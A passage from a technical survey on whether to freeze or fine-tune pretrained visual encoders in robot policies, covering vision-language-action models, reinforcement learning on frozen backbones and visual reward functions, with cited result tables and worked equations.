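X Square Robot, one of the groups behind CoRP, found an even larger cost on real robots. Its *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares four ways of training on five tasks:

| Training | Average progress |
|---|---|
| Action tokens and flow loss both train the backbone | 57.0% |
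| Flow loss blocked at first, then let through | 49.6% |
| Flow loss without action tokens | 36.6% |
| Flow loss blocked throughout | 31.9% |

All four versions trained on image-text data, and they answered questions about pictures roughly equally well, with the insulated one slightly ahead. So blocking the flow loss lowered progress by 25 points and did very little to preserve that ability. After the early part of training, the flow loss supplied only about 5% of the backbone's updates, so it seems unlikely to have done much damage by then. The damage that Kumar and colleagues describe would come earlier, while the head's predictions are still inaccurate.

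The company's finished model, trained with all the losses connected, still scored 15 points lower than the original backbone on one general test of questions about photographs. It scored 21.8 points higher at locating objects in robot camera images. The four training methods had similar results on picture questions, so most of this shift probably comes from learning actions at all, regardless of which loss is used.

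The evidence that action tokens help coupled models is less consistent. The tokens added 20 points of progress in X Square Robot's tests and 10 in driving, but the coupled models did better without them in Hancock and colleagues' manipulation tests.

One real-robot study does favour insulation. *FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026) trained π0.5 further on two-armed tasks and ran each version 150 times. Among versions that also learned to name the next step of the task in words, success was 28.0% with insulation and 24.7% without it. Among versions without that language training, it was 26.0% with insulation and 17.3% without. Each figure has an error of 3 to 4 points, so only the second gap is suggestive. That gap does appear where Driess and colleagues' results would predict it, in the model with no language data to protect it.

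Choghari and colleagues had to add insulation themselves because the public LeRobot version of π0.5 didn't support it. Fine-tuning π0.5 with that version lets the action loss reach the backbone, so a weak result from such a baseline isn't evidence against insulation.

Other groups have adopted the method without publishing a comparison. Ren, Liu and colleagues (*LabVLA*, 2026) used it in a model for laboratory work and report that letting the flow loss reach the backbone made its features less reliable. Their model succeeded in 70.0% of simulated tasks under changed conditions, compared with 63.2% for π0, but the two models also differ in backbone and training data.

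### Training the action expert first

Robot researchers have also tried Kumar and colleagues' remedy. *Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space* (2025), which covers an earlier model in the Wall-OSS series, describes freezing the backbone while the new action output trains, then unfreezing the backbone and training both together.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, changed the first stage by hiding the instruction. A robot dataset pairs hundreds of images with a single instruction, so an untrained expert can learn to predict movements from the images and ignore the words. The expert first learns movements from the frozen backbone's image features. They then add the instruction and more attention layers, and train the expert again, either alone or together with the backbone. They tested this on simulated pick-and-place tasks with familiar objects, unseen objects, unseen containers, and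 unseen objects in unseen surroundings.

| Expert trained first | Backbone | Average of four tests | Unseen objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Trained by the action loss | 61% | 34% |
| No | Behind a stop-gradient | 57% | 40% |
| Yes | Behind a stop-gradient | 81% | 62% |
| Yes | Trained by the action loss | 83% | 58% |

Training the expert first made far more difference than the stop-gradient. The insulated versions here apparently had no action-token loss, so their backbone was in effect frozen. They therefore don't test the full method of Driess and colleagues, but they do show that a frozen backbone can support a working policy, though on picking and placing, which is easier than folding shirts. This expert also reprocesses the image features in its own layers, which may supply some of what the backbone lacks.

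Two other experiments found no advantage in a delayed connection. Hancock and colleagues' coupled driving model with tokens completed 62.5% of the route when the expert trained first, compared with 70.3% when everything trained together from the start. X Square Robot's model lost 7 points when the flow loss reached the backbone only later. Hancock and colleagues fixed the total number of steps, so their expert-first model had 200,000 steps of joint training instead of 300,000, which may explain some of its deficit. The kind of test may also matter, since Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts a benefit on unfamiliar inputs, and in the APT experiments training the expert first added 10 points with familiar objects and 24 to 28 in the other three tests.

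## Reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained encoder

The policies in the earlier sections learned from demonstrations, which pair every image with an action to copy. In reinforcement learning, a single reward at the end of an attempt may be the only feedback on several hundred actions. Many researchers freeze the encoder in this setting because they expect training on such a weak signal to damage good features. In all the experiments below, a simulator or a person supplies the reward, so changing the encoder cannot cause reward drift.

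### Why the training signal is noisier

Imitation learning trains a policy to match recorded actions, which stay fixed during training. A basic reinforcement learning method instead makes an action more likely if the attempt that included it went better than usual, and less likely if the attempt went worse.

Suppose a robot grips a cup from the left or the right equally often, and the attempt succeeds 55% of the time after a left grip and 45% after a right one. An update based on one attempt favours the left grip if a left grip succeeded or a right grip failed, which happens 55% of the time. The other 45% of updates wrongly favour the right grip. The robot would need about 400 attempts before the average update was two standard errors from zero. A single demonstration by an expert who grips from the left gives the correct direction.

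Many methods reduce this noise with a critic, a network that estimates the total future reward Q(x, a) of taking action a when the features are x. The critic learns to match

target = r + γ · Q(x′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, x′ and a′ are the next features and action, and γ is a number slightly below 1. When rewards are rare, the target consists almost entirely of the critic's own estimate. At the start of training that estimate is close to random, so an encoder that receives the critic's gradient learns to support wrong values.

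An untrained head can distort features in imitation learning too, as Kumar and colleagues showed, but there the head soon fits its fixed targets. A critic's targets keep changing because the value of a scene depends on what the policy will do next. For example, a scene with a cup near the edge of a table has a much higher value under a skilled policy than under a clumsy one. The policy also determines which images the robot collects, so the training data change as the policy improves.

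Large batches and small learning rates can average out much of this noise. Experiments are needed to determine whether it harms an encoder in practice.

### Early evidence from games

*Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2021) compared freezing and fine-tuning on 26 Atari games. Its method, SGI, pretrains an encoder on recorded play without using the rewards. It combines three losses: predicting the features of future frames, inferring which action led from one frame to the next, and learning to reach goals taken from the recordings. The agent then had 100,000 steps, about two hours of play, to learn each game. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is human level.

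| Treatment of the encoder | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.343 | 0.565 |
| Fine-tuned at the ordinary learning rate | 0.429 | 0.845 |
| Frozen | 0.499 | 0.971 |
| Fine-tuned at a rate about 100 times lower | 0.679 | 1.149 |

Freezing beat ordinary fine-tuning, but fine-tuning at a much lower learning rate beat both. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that gradients early in training disrupt the pretrained features, and that features fitted to early value estimates may suit later ones poorly. The scores fit this explanation but don't test it, because the team measured the features only during pretraining.

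During fine-tuning, SGI trains the encoder with its self-prediction loss as well as the reward. Without that loss, the median at the reduced rate fell to 0.452, below the frozen encoder's 0.499, although the mean, 1.114, was still higher than the frozen encoder's. It is therefore unclear how much an encoder gains from the reinforcement learning loss alone.

The collapse that the study found came from a pretraining loss that did not use reward. When self-prediction was the only pretraining loss, the features of different frames became increasingly similar, and the median score after fine-tuning was 0.009, far worse than with no pretraining. Adding the action-inference loss prevented the collapse and raised the median to 0.629. Lee, Lee and colleagues later prevented this kind of collapse by penalising correlations between features (*On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised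 Representation Learning*, 2023).

These results only partly apply to robots. Each encoder was pretrained on the same game used for reinforcement learning, so fine-tuning had less to improve than it would in an encoder pretrained on photographs.

### When good features are not enough

Arnold and Sha (2023), in *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL*, found that freezing can fail even when the encoder comes from a closely related task. When a simulated figure that had learned to walk then had to run, a frozen encoder did no better than one trained on the new task from random weights. In a simple video game where an agent had to jump over obstacles in new positions, the frozen encoder did clearly worse than one trained from random weights.

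In the jumping game, the agent should jump when it is 14 pixels from the obstacle and otherwise move right. A linear probe recovered this distance from the frozen features to within about a pixel and picked the best action every time, so the problem was not missing information. However, the probe learned from the correct answers, which the policy never received.

Fine-tuning made the features easier to learn from. Arnold and Sha counted how many of each image's five nearest neighbours in feature space required the same action. The share rose from 91% with the frozen encoder to 99% after fine-tuning. A good probe score is therefore weaker support for freezing in reinforcement learning than in imitation learning, where the policy, like the probe, is trained on correct answers.

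Their third test was navigation through scanned buildings, with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Freezing worked well here. For fine-tuning, they searched over learning rates for the encoder and selected 0.000001, the smallest they tried. At that rate the encoder barely changed, so fine-tuning was nearly the same as freezing and performed about equally well. Arnold and Sha suspect that reinforcement learning updates were too noisy to improve such an encoder.

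Training only the later layers worked much better than either. They chose the layers using probes that predict the value of each action. If a layer's pretrained features predicted these values about as well as its fine-tuned features, they kept that layer frozen. In imitation learning, by contrast, Sharma and colleagues improved results a lot by adding an adapter at the first layer. Demonstrations may give a signal clean enough to adjust early layers safely, though the tasks and encoders also differ.

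They improved the results further with a loss that makes the policy choose similar actions for two altered versions of one image:

loss = ½ KL(sg[π(·|z₁)] ‖ π(·|h(z₂))) + ½ KL(sg[π(·|z₂)] ‖ π(·|h(z₁)))

Here z₁ and z₂ are the features of the two versions, π gives the action probabilities, h is a small trainable network, sg is the stop-gradient, and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A policy that ignored the image would also satisfy this loss, so the loss is useful only alongside the reinforcement learning loss. Like self-prediction in SGI, it gives the encoder a training signal that does not depend on a noisy reward.

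### Alternating reinforcement learning with imitation

A VLA has far more weights to disturb than a game-playing agent, and a robot can make far fewer attempts. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model with Online Reinforcement Learning*, tried standard reinforcement learning on a VLA with a 3-billion-parameter backbone and found it unstable. Their alternative, iRe-VLA, lets rewards train only a small action head:

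1. Train the backbone and the head on demonstrations, using LoRA for the backbone.
2. Freeze the backbone and add a critic. Train the head by reinforcement learning on a new task, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
3. Save the successful attempts. Train the backbone and head to imitate both these attempts and the original demonstrations.
4. Return to step 2 with the next task.

Step 3 turns an uncertain reward into fixed targets. The backbone still learns from what the robot discovered, but through an imitation loss. Replaying the old demonstrations also protects against forgetting.

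The comparison method used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy's action probabilities. It trained the backbone as well as the head and replayed the same demonstrations after each task. Averaging the reported success rates within each group gives:

| Tasks | Before reinforcement learning | PPO with replay | iRe-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
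| Metaworld, 25 tasks with demonstrations | 83% | 69% | 83% |
| Metaworld, 5 new tasks practised | 41% | 35% | 89% |
| Metaworld, 10 tasks never practised | 51% | 39% | 80% |
| Franka Kitchen, 7 tasks | 75% | 50% | 93% |

Guo and colleagues report that direct reinforcement learning lowered success on four of the five new Metaworld tasks. In their final results, three of the five ended below their starting level, the worst falling from 32% to 4%. They trained only LoRA matrices in the backbone, so keeping its original weights intact apparently did not prevent these declines.

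They attribute the drops to noisy gradients that harm the pretrained features, and they describe freezing as a way to avoid collapse. But the collapse they observed was in success rates, and they did not measure whether the features of different images became alike. The 14-point loss on the original Metaworld tasks looks like forgetting, although the head had also changed and may account for some of it. They do not report trying a much lower learning rate for the backbone, the remedy that worked best on Atari.

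Performance fell when the backbone also stayed frozen in step 3, so it did need to change. Updating it with the imitation loss was safe.

On a real arm, the team compared iRe-VLA only with the model it started from, because direct reinforcement learning on the whole model needed more computing power than their local machine had. About an hour of practice per task raised the success rate for picking up eggplants and carrots from 35% to 80%. The success rate on objects the robot had never practised with rose from 37% to 61%.

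### A small actor on a frozen VLA

In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) at Physical Intelligence kept the backbone frozen throughout reinforcement learning. They used π0.6, a successor to π0.5, on tasks where errors of a millimetre matter: driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable.

They first fine-tuned the VLA on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations of the task. They also trained a readout that compresses its features into one vector, the RL token. A small transformer g receives the VLA's final features z₁ to z_M and an extra learned vector e, and its output at the last position is the token:

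z_RL = g(z₁, …, z_M, e) at position M + 1

A decoder then reconstructs the features z₁ to z_M in order, each from the token and the features before it. The squared reconstruction error trains the readout and the decoder. A stop-gradient keeps this loss from changing the VLA. Without it, training could make the features easier to reconstruct by making them all alike.

The team then froze the VLA and the readout and trained two small networks from scratch, a critic and an actor that chooses the movements. For three of the tasks, each had only two layers of 256 units. The actor receives the token, the state of the robot and the movements ã that the VLA proposes. It learns to minimise

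−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

The first term favours movements with high critic scores, and the second keeps them close to the VLA's proposal. The software replaces the proposal with zeros in half of the training examples so that the actor doesn't simply copy it.

This design reduces the noise in other ways. The actor chooses ten movements at a time, so a phase of 1,000 control steps involves only 100 decisions, and information about success passes back through fewer steps. The VLA also handles the easy parts of the task, such as picking up the screwdriver, which leaves the difficult part to reinforcement learning. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure and can step in to correct the robot.

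With 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data per task, the method made the difficult part of the task up to three times faster. On the screw task, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%. On the Ethernet task, half of the robot's attempts were faster than every human demonstration.

When Xu and colleagues replaced the RL token with features from a frozen ResNet-10 pretrained on ImageNet, the number of successful Ethernet insertions in ten minutes fell by half. Both encoders were frozen, but the better one had already been trained on robot data and on demonstrations of the task. The result supports adapting the encoder by imitation before freezing it. None of the runs trained the VLA on rewards, so they don't show what effect that would have had.

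Removing the term that keeps the actor near the VLA's proposal hurt performance even more than replacing the token. Much of the method's success therefore comes from starting with a competent policy and making limited changes to it.

Physical Intelligence has also trained a whole VLA from rewards, using an earlier method called RECAP that Xu and colleagues describe. RECAP estimates how much better or worse than expected each recorded action turned out, then trains the entire model on the recordings with the better actions marked. It more than doubled the rate at which robots successfully completed tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry. Like iRe-VLA, RECAP trains the backbone on recorded actions, which give it a steadier target than a changing critic does.

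### Unfreezing the backbone when perception fails

In *Z-1*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the backbone directly with a reinforcement learning loss, but only for selected tasks. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 1,199 public demonstrations from RoboCasa's simulated kitchens, then used reinforcement learning to improve it one task at a time. By default, they trained only the action expert. They unfroze the backbone if the starting success rate was low, if training the expert alone brought little progress, or if failures during training pointed to poor perception, such as misjudging where an object was.

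The algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has no critic. It runs a group of attempts, eight by default, and scores each one against the others:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the robot learns nothing from them.

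An attempt can also fail because the arm approached the object badly, even if the grasp was good. In some tasks, the eight attempts therefore share the same approach. The simulator copies the scene when the approach ends, so comparing the attempts reflects the later movements more cleanly.

Average success over 24 tasks rose from 67.4% to 80.6%. The largest gain was in turning on a tap, from 29.2% to 98.4%.

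Unfreezing was tested on turning on a stove, which requires the robot to locate a small knob. Success rose from 37.5% in 48 attempts to 56.2% in 64, a gain with a standard error of about 9 points. This gain combines the effects of reinforcement learning and unfreezing, but the training curves separate them. The policy with a trainable backbone stayed ahead of the one with a frozen backbone, which improved little. This supports unfreezing, though only on one task.

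Unfreezing did not solve the perception problem, either. X-WAM, a competing model that also uses depth information, reached 80% on the same stove task.

Cao and colleagues trained a backbone on rewards without the breakdown that Guo and colleagues saw. One likely reason is that GRPO has no critic, so the backbone receives no gradients from untrained value estimates. Their batches of 1,024 examples and low learning rate of 0.000005 would also help. In addition, each Z-1 policy was scored only on its own task, so forgetting the others would not lower its score, while iRe-VLA used one model for all the tasks in a benchmark. An experiment that held the model and tasks fixed and varied only the algorithm and learning rate would show which of these matters.

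### When the scene looks different

Freezing might still be worthwhile if it helps a policy cope with scenes that look unlike its training data. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, tested this in simulated houses where an agent had to find an object such as a bed or fridge. They then changed the wall and floor materials, lighting, sky, objects and clutter, but kept the floor plan, goal location and starting points the same.

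The experiments compared PPO with TD-MPC2, which learns to predict future features, rewards and values and plans with those predictions. Each algorithm used either an encoder trained from scratch or a frozen DINOv2 encoder. PPO was also tested with frozen MAE and I-JEPA encoders, which learned by predicting hidden parts of images. Every agent trained in five houses with five random seeds in each.

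| Agent | Original house | Everything changed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, encoder from scratch | 94% | 29% |
| PPO, frozen MAE | 92% | 25% |
| PPO, frozen I-JEPA | 90% | 37% |
| PPO, frozen DINOv2 | 92% | 66% |
| TD-MPC2, encoder from scratch | 99% | 51% |
| TD-MPC2, frozen DINOv2 | 99% | 83% |

Frozen DINOv2 gave a large advantage with both methods. Frozen MAE did no better than an encoder trained from scratch, so freezing alone does not make a policy robust. DINOv2 is larger than MAE and was trained on more images with a different loss, and any of these differences could explain its lead.

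When Srivastava and colleagues replaced only the goal object with another of the same type, the success rate of PPO trained from scratch fell from 94% to 58%, although few pixels had changed. Its encoder had apparently learned to recognise one particular bed or fridge. Agents with frozen encoders still succeeded at least 82% of the time. New wall and floor materials reduced almost every agent's performance more than any other single change, including for agents with DINOv2. The agents may have been using the old surfaces as landmarks, since each had trained in just one house.

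This experiment compares frozen encoders with encoders trained from scratch. It does not include a fine-tuned DINOv2, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning would have lost the advantage.

Earlier studies disagree about whether pretrained encoders help agents that learn a model of their environment. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that pretrained encoders neither sped up learning nor improved results in unfamiliar conditions. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that those tests were too mild. The agents had seen 80% of the variations in colour and position during training and were tested on the rest. An encoder trained from scratch can learn to ignore the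 kinds of change it meets in training, so pretraining should help most with kinds of change that were absent from training.

Jones and colleagues therefore added such changes, including a new table texture for a robot arm, and fog, rain and darkness for a simulated car. They used DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict what its camera will see and trains on those predictions. They replaced its usual encoder with DINOv2 or CLIP, and either froze the new encoder, fine-tuned all of it, or trained only the last quarter of its layers. The encoder's learning rate was a tenth of the rate for the rest of the system.

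Under the most extreme changes, pretrained encoders did much better than training from scratch, and partial fine-tuning gave the best average performance. In the driving task's familiar conditions, both fine-tuned versions of DINOv2 beat the frozen one, and frozen CLIP did worst. CLIP supplied only one summary vector per image, while DINOv2 supplied features for 256 patches, so freezing may not be the main reason for CLIP's poor result. Encoders that retained more of their pretrained features tended to perform better in new conditions. This fits the case for limiting fine-tuning, but the evidence comes from only two encoders, with three seeds per setting.

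Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a similar compromise in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder*. They froze the first three layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained the last one as part of DreamerV3. With this encoder, DreamerV3 learned simulated control tasks faster than with its usual one.

DreamerV3 trains its encoder to reconstruct images and predict rewards and future states, and it trains its policy separately on the resulting representation. Reconstructing images gives the encoder a steady training signal even when rewards are rare. The success of partial fine-tuning in DreamerV3 may therefore not carry over to an agent like PPO, whose encoder learns only from the policy and value losses.

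## Visual rewards from a fixed encoder and from one fine-tuned beforehand

In the reinforcement learning experiments above, a simulator or a person supplied the reward. A visual reward function instead computes it from camera images, so the reward for the same images can change if the encoder changes while the policy learns. The systems in this section avoid this by freezing the reward's encoder before policy learning starts, although some first train it on robot data.

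### Two ways to turn features into a reward

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, designed the encoder VIP to supply rewards as well as policy inputs. The user provides a picture g of the finished task. With φ(o) for the features of image o, the similarity to the goal and the reward for moving from one frame to the next are:

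S(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

reward = S(o_{t+1}; g) − S(o_t; g)

If the distance to the goal falls from 1.0 to 0.7, the reward is +0.3. If it then rises to 0.8, the next reward is −0.1. Over an attempt, the distances in between cancel, and the rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. A robot therefore gains no extra reward by moving back and forth. The individual rewards still matter because a learning algorithm uses them to estimate which actions helped. If the distance rises briefly during a correct movement, the robot gets a penalty.

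A goal picture shows only the end of a task. The optimal-transport reward, which Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods*, used to compare encoders, instead matches the robot's whole attempt to a demonstration. Let both have T frames, with features z_t for the robot and z′_s for the demonstration:

1. Compute the cost of matching each pair of frames, C_ts = 1 − cos(z_t, z′_s).
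2. Find the non-negative weights μ_ts that minimise the total cost Σ C_ts μ_ts, where every robot frame and every demonstration frame must have a total weight of 1/T.
3. Give robot frame t the reward −Σ_s C_ts μ_ts.

Suppose a demonstration has three frames, in which the arm reaches a cup, grasps it and lifts it. The robot reaches and grasps correctly, but the cup slips and stays on the table. The costs might be:

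| | Demonstration: reach | Demonstration: grasp | Demonstration: lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: reach | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Robot: grasp | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Robot: cup slips | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The optimal matching pairs the frames in order, with a weight of 1/3 each. The rewards are 0, 0 and −0.4/3, or about −0.13. If each robot frame could match the closest demonstration frame, the last one would match the grasp and lose only 0.03. The fixed weights prevent this because they require some robot frame to match the lift. However, the formula ignores order, so a robot that passed through the same frames backwards would receive the same total reward.

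Both rewards use the encoder's raw distances. If an encoder made every cost in the table 0.01, the reward for each frame would be about −0.003 whatever the robot did.

### Fourteen frozen encoders and three ways of learning

Hu and colleagues tested whether the encoders that work best as policy inputs also give the best rewards. They froze 14 encoders and used each for behaviour cloning and for reinforcement learning, both with the simulator's reward and with the optimal-transport reward. The 21 simulated tasks came from MetaWorld, Franka Kitchen and Robosuite, another set of manipulation tasks. Policies received images but no joint readings. The optimal-transport reward used one demonstration per task.

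Behaviour cloning worked best with R3M, the encoder pretrained on first-person video. VICRegL, pretrained only on ImageNet photographs, did nearly as well. But with the visual reward, R3M succeeded only 25% of the time and ranked second from last. MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of photographs, scored near zero in all three environments.

The best reward encoders included MoCo v2, VICRegL and DINO, which all learned during pretraining to produce similar overall features for altered versions of the same image. Two encoders whose pretraining emphasised local features, PixPro and DenseCL, did poorly as rewards. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the imitation experiments, where policies often failed for lack of local detail. A reward that compares whole images may work better if small differences in appearance have little effect on the features.

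The reinforcement learning results were too noisy to rank the encoders. CLIP did extremely well in MetaWorld but came last in Robosuite. When Hu and colleagues repeated the MetaWorld experiment with six new random seeds, R3M's success changed by about 25 points. They estimate that a reliable comparison of two encoders needs 40 or more runs, far more than most studies of freezing in reinforcement learning have used.

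Different measurements predicted success with the two imitation methods. For behaviour cloning, Hu and colleagues trained a linear probe to recover object positions, joint positions and other facts about the Franka Kitchen scenes. The probe's error correlated with success there at −0.78, so encoders whose features contained more of this information generally gave better policies.

The best predictor of success under the visual reward was accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs. Hu and colleagues classified each photograph by looking up the labels of the most similar photographs in feature space. Across the encoders pretrained on ImageNet, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.91 with success under the visual reward. Like the reward, the classifier uses distances between features directly and has no trainable layer to correct them. MAE had only 27.4% accuracy and also did very poorly under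 the visual reward, so it probably accounts for part of the correlation.

MAE's failure shows how features can contain information that a distance formula cannot use. Hu and colleagues matched two expert demonstrations of opening a door. With MoCo v2, each frame matched mainly the frames at the same stage of the other demonstration. With MAE, nearly all the frames looked equally similar. Hu and colleagues suspect that MAE's feature vectors all point in roughly the same direction. For example, the features (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but a policy head can still separate them by giving the first number no weight and the second a large weight. Subtracting the average feature vector before measuring similarity would be an easy way to test this explanation.

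For the purposes of the reward, MAE had in effect collapsed before any robot training began. Freezing it only preserved the uninformative distances.

In October 2026, *Sensorimotor Alignment* ranked the same 14 encoders by S², the score for whether scenes with similar features call for similar movements, using 6,000 recorded robot episodes and training no policies. S² correlated at 0.77 with success under the visual reward. For behaviour cloning, the correlation was 0.68 with the fewest demonstrations and 0.24 with the most, apparently because a policy head can compensate for poorly suited features when it has enough data. S² did not correlate positively with success when the simulator supplied the reward, but the underlying results in that setting were unreliable.

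S² covers all 14 encoders, including those pretrained on video, but it correlated less strongly with reward quality than ImageNet classification did. The two correlations come from different sets of encoders, so they don't show which test is better. Neither test requires training a robot, so an engineer could run both before choosing a reward encoder.

### How a fixed reward can still mislead

A fixed reward can't drift, but a robot can find ways to score well on it without doing the task. Ma and colleagues tested this on 12 Franka Kitchen tasks seen from three cameras. A search program tried action sequences in the simulator and kept those with the highest visual reward. With VIP it solved about 30% of the tasks, and 44% with a larger search budget. With R3M or an ImageNet encoder, a larger budget often made the results worse, because the search found action sequences that scored highly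 without completing the task.

Searching more is a useful test of any visual reward. If the reward rises but true success falls, the reward is wrong in places that the search can reach. The encoder never changed here, so reward drift cannot explain the decline in success.

Ma and colleagues also tested VIP's reward on a real arm, with about 20 demonstrations per task. They trained policies by reward-weighted regression, a form of imitation that gives more weight to actions followed by a high reward:

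loss = −average of exp(τ · reward) · log π(a | φ(o))

Here π(a | φ(o)) is the probability the policy gives to the demonstrated action, and τ controls how much the reward affects each action's weight. At τ = 0, every action has the same weight and the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning. Comparing the method with behaviour cloning, using the same encoder and demonstrations, therefore tests what the reward adds.

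| Task | VIP, weighted by reward | VIP, ordinary cloning | R3M, weighted by reward | R3M, ordinary cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Push a bottle | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Place a toy melon | 60% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 90% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

VIP's reward helped on all four tasks, and most on the two with several stages. R3M's reward helped on the two pushing tasks and made no difference on the harder ones. Each result comes from only 10 trials.

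The team then tried training VIP from scratch on the task's own demonstrations and freezing it before policy learning. Every trial of the resulting policies failed, and the robot's safety system stopped nearly all of them. The encoder had apparently overfitted to the 20 demonstrations. It also failed with ordinary cloning, so poor policy inputs were at least part of the problem, and little can be concluded about its reward alone. Still, freezing an encoder before policy learning doesn't help if its earlier training went badly.

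### Fine-tuning the encoder before the policy

Starting from pretrained weights gives much better results with a small robot dataset. In *LIV*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) extended VIP to goals described in words. They trained CLIP further on 90,000 video clips of people working in kitchens to produce the LIV model. They then fine-tuned either LIV or the original CLIP on robot recordings and froze the encoder before using it for a policy or a reward.

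The same loss serves for both stages of training. For a video with first frame o₁, last frame g and description l, its main form is:

loss = (1 − γ) · average[−S(o₁; g)] + log average[exp(S(o; g) + 1 − γ · S(o′; g))] + CLIP term

CLIP term = average[−log(exp(cos(g, l)) / average of exp(cos(g′, l)))]

Here o and o′ are neighbouring frames, g′ ranges over the last frames of the videos in the batch, and cos(g, l) is the similarity between image features and text features. S is the cosine similarity divided by 1 − γ, where γ is slightly below 1.

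The first part of the loss makes the opening frame more similar to the goal. The second part is large when similarity to the goal does not rise from one frame to the next. Together they favour features in which similarity to the goal rises gradually through the video. The CLIP term makes the last frame similar to its own description and less similar to other descriptions, so a sentence can serve as the goal.

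Ma and colleagues compared this loss with the CLIP term alone, which is CLIP's original training loss, and with the CLIP term plus time-contrastive learning. Time-contrastive learning pulls together the features of frames that are close in time and pushes apart those of more distant frames. After fine-tuning LIV with each loss, they plotted how close every frame in the Franka Kitchen demonstrations was to the final image and to the instruction.

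With LIV's loss, both curves showed almost steady progress toward the goal and ended at similar values. With the CLIP term alone, the two curves nearly coincided because fine-tuning had given the last frame and the instruction almost the same embedding. But progress became uneven and varied a lot between demonstrations. The time-contrastive version also lacked smooth progress.

The CLIP term never uses the frames before the last one. Their features still change, because all frames pass through the same weights, but no part of the loss keeps them in order. Suppose the similarity to the instruction over five frames is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 before fine-tuning, and 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 afterwards. The rewards change from four steps of +0.2 to +0.2, −0.2, +0.1 and +0.7. The total is still 0.8, but most of it now comes in the last step, and one correct movement gets a negative reward.

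The LIV paper describes this as collapse of the intermediate features. The curves show that the reward stopped measuring progress, but they don't show that different frames came to have nearly the same features. If the features were all alike, the curves would be flat, but they were erratic. Measuring the distances between the intermediate frames' features would show whether they had collapsed. The curves also come from the demonstrations used for fine-tuning, so they don't show how the reward behaves on new attempts.

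Fine-tuning changed the reward for identical behaviour, but it was finished before policy learning began, so each policy trained on a fixed reward. An engineer can also plot curves like these before training a policy and reject an encoder whose curves don't show progress.

The team tested each encoder in two ways. They trained policies on its frozen features by behaviour cloning, and they used its reward to choose action sequences in a planner. The results with the original CLIP as the starting point were:

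| Fine-tuning of CLIP | Cloning, Kitchen | Cloning, MetaWorld | Planning, Kitchen | Planning, MetaWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 19.4% | 0% | 18.2% |
| CLIP term only | 14.0% | 16.4% | 3.2% | 30.7% |
| LIV's loss | 26.8% | 33.9% | 15.2% | 45.3% |

Fine-tuning with the CLIP term made CLIP a worse policy input but improved planning with its reward. Ma and colleagues attribute this to their planners scoring each sequence of actions only by its final image. In the five-frame example, the two encoders would be equivalent for such a planner. A policy needs useful features at every step, as would a reinforcement learning algorithm that relied on a reward at every step. The team tested LIV's rewards only with planners, so although the damage to the curves is clear, its effect on a robot learning from them is still a prediction.

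LIV's loss gave the highest average in every column. Its advantage in the first column is within the variation between runs, although another table in the paper lists the same result as 33.0%. The time-contrastive version was hard to tune. Its best setting reached 25.3% in the Kitchen cloning test. In MetaWorld, training diverged at three of the four settings, and the fourth gave 14.4%, below CLIP without fine-tuning.

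Fine-tuning helped even with a small dataset. With only 10 demonstrations per task in the Kitchen, fine-tuning CLIP with LIV's loss raised cloning success from 7.3% to 22.0%, whereas training VIP from scratch on 20 real demonstrations failed completely. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that fine-tuning on so little data works because the weights are pretrained.

Ma and colleagues also gave the planner random instructions to check whether the rewards depended on the goal. Success with fine-tuned LIV fell from 20.0% to zero, as expected of a reward that depends on the goal. With pretrained R3M, it rose from 8.8% to 12.1%. R3M's score favoured any visible change in the scene, which in a kitchen full of movable objects sometimes completes a task by accident. Without this check, R3M would have looked like a better reward than pretrained LIV, which had a success rate of 1.3%.

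### Reading success from frozen features

Training a small readout on top of the encoder is another way to get a better reward without changing the encoder's features. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) looked for information about success in the features of policies that had learned only to imitate. They recorded 1,400 successful and failed attempts at LIBERO-Goal's tasks and gave each frame a target value. In a successful attempt of T steps, the frame at step t had the value

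v_t = 0.99^(T − 1 − t)

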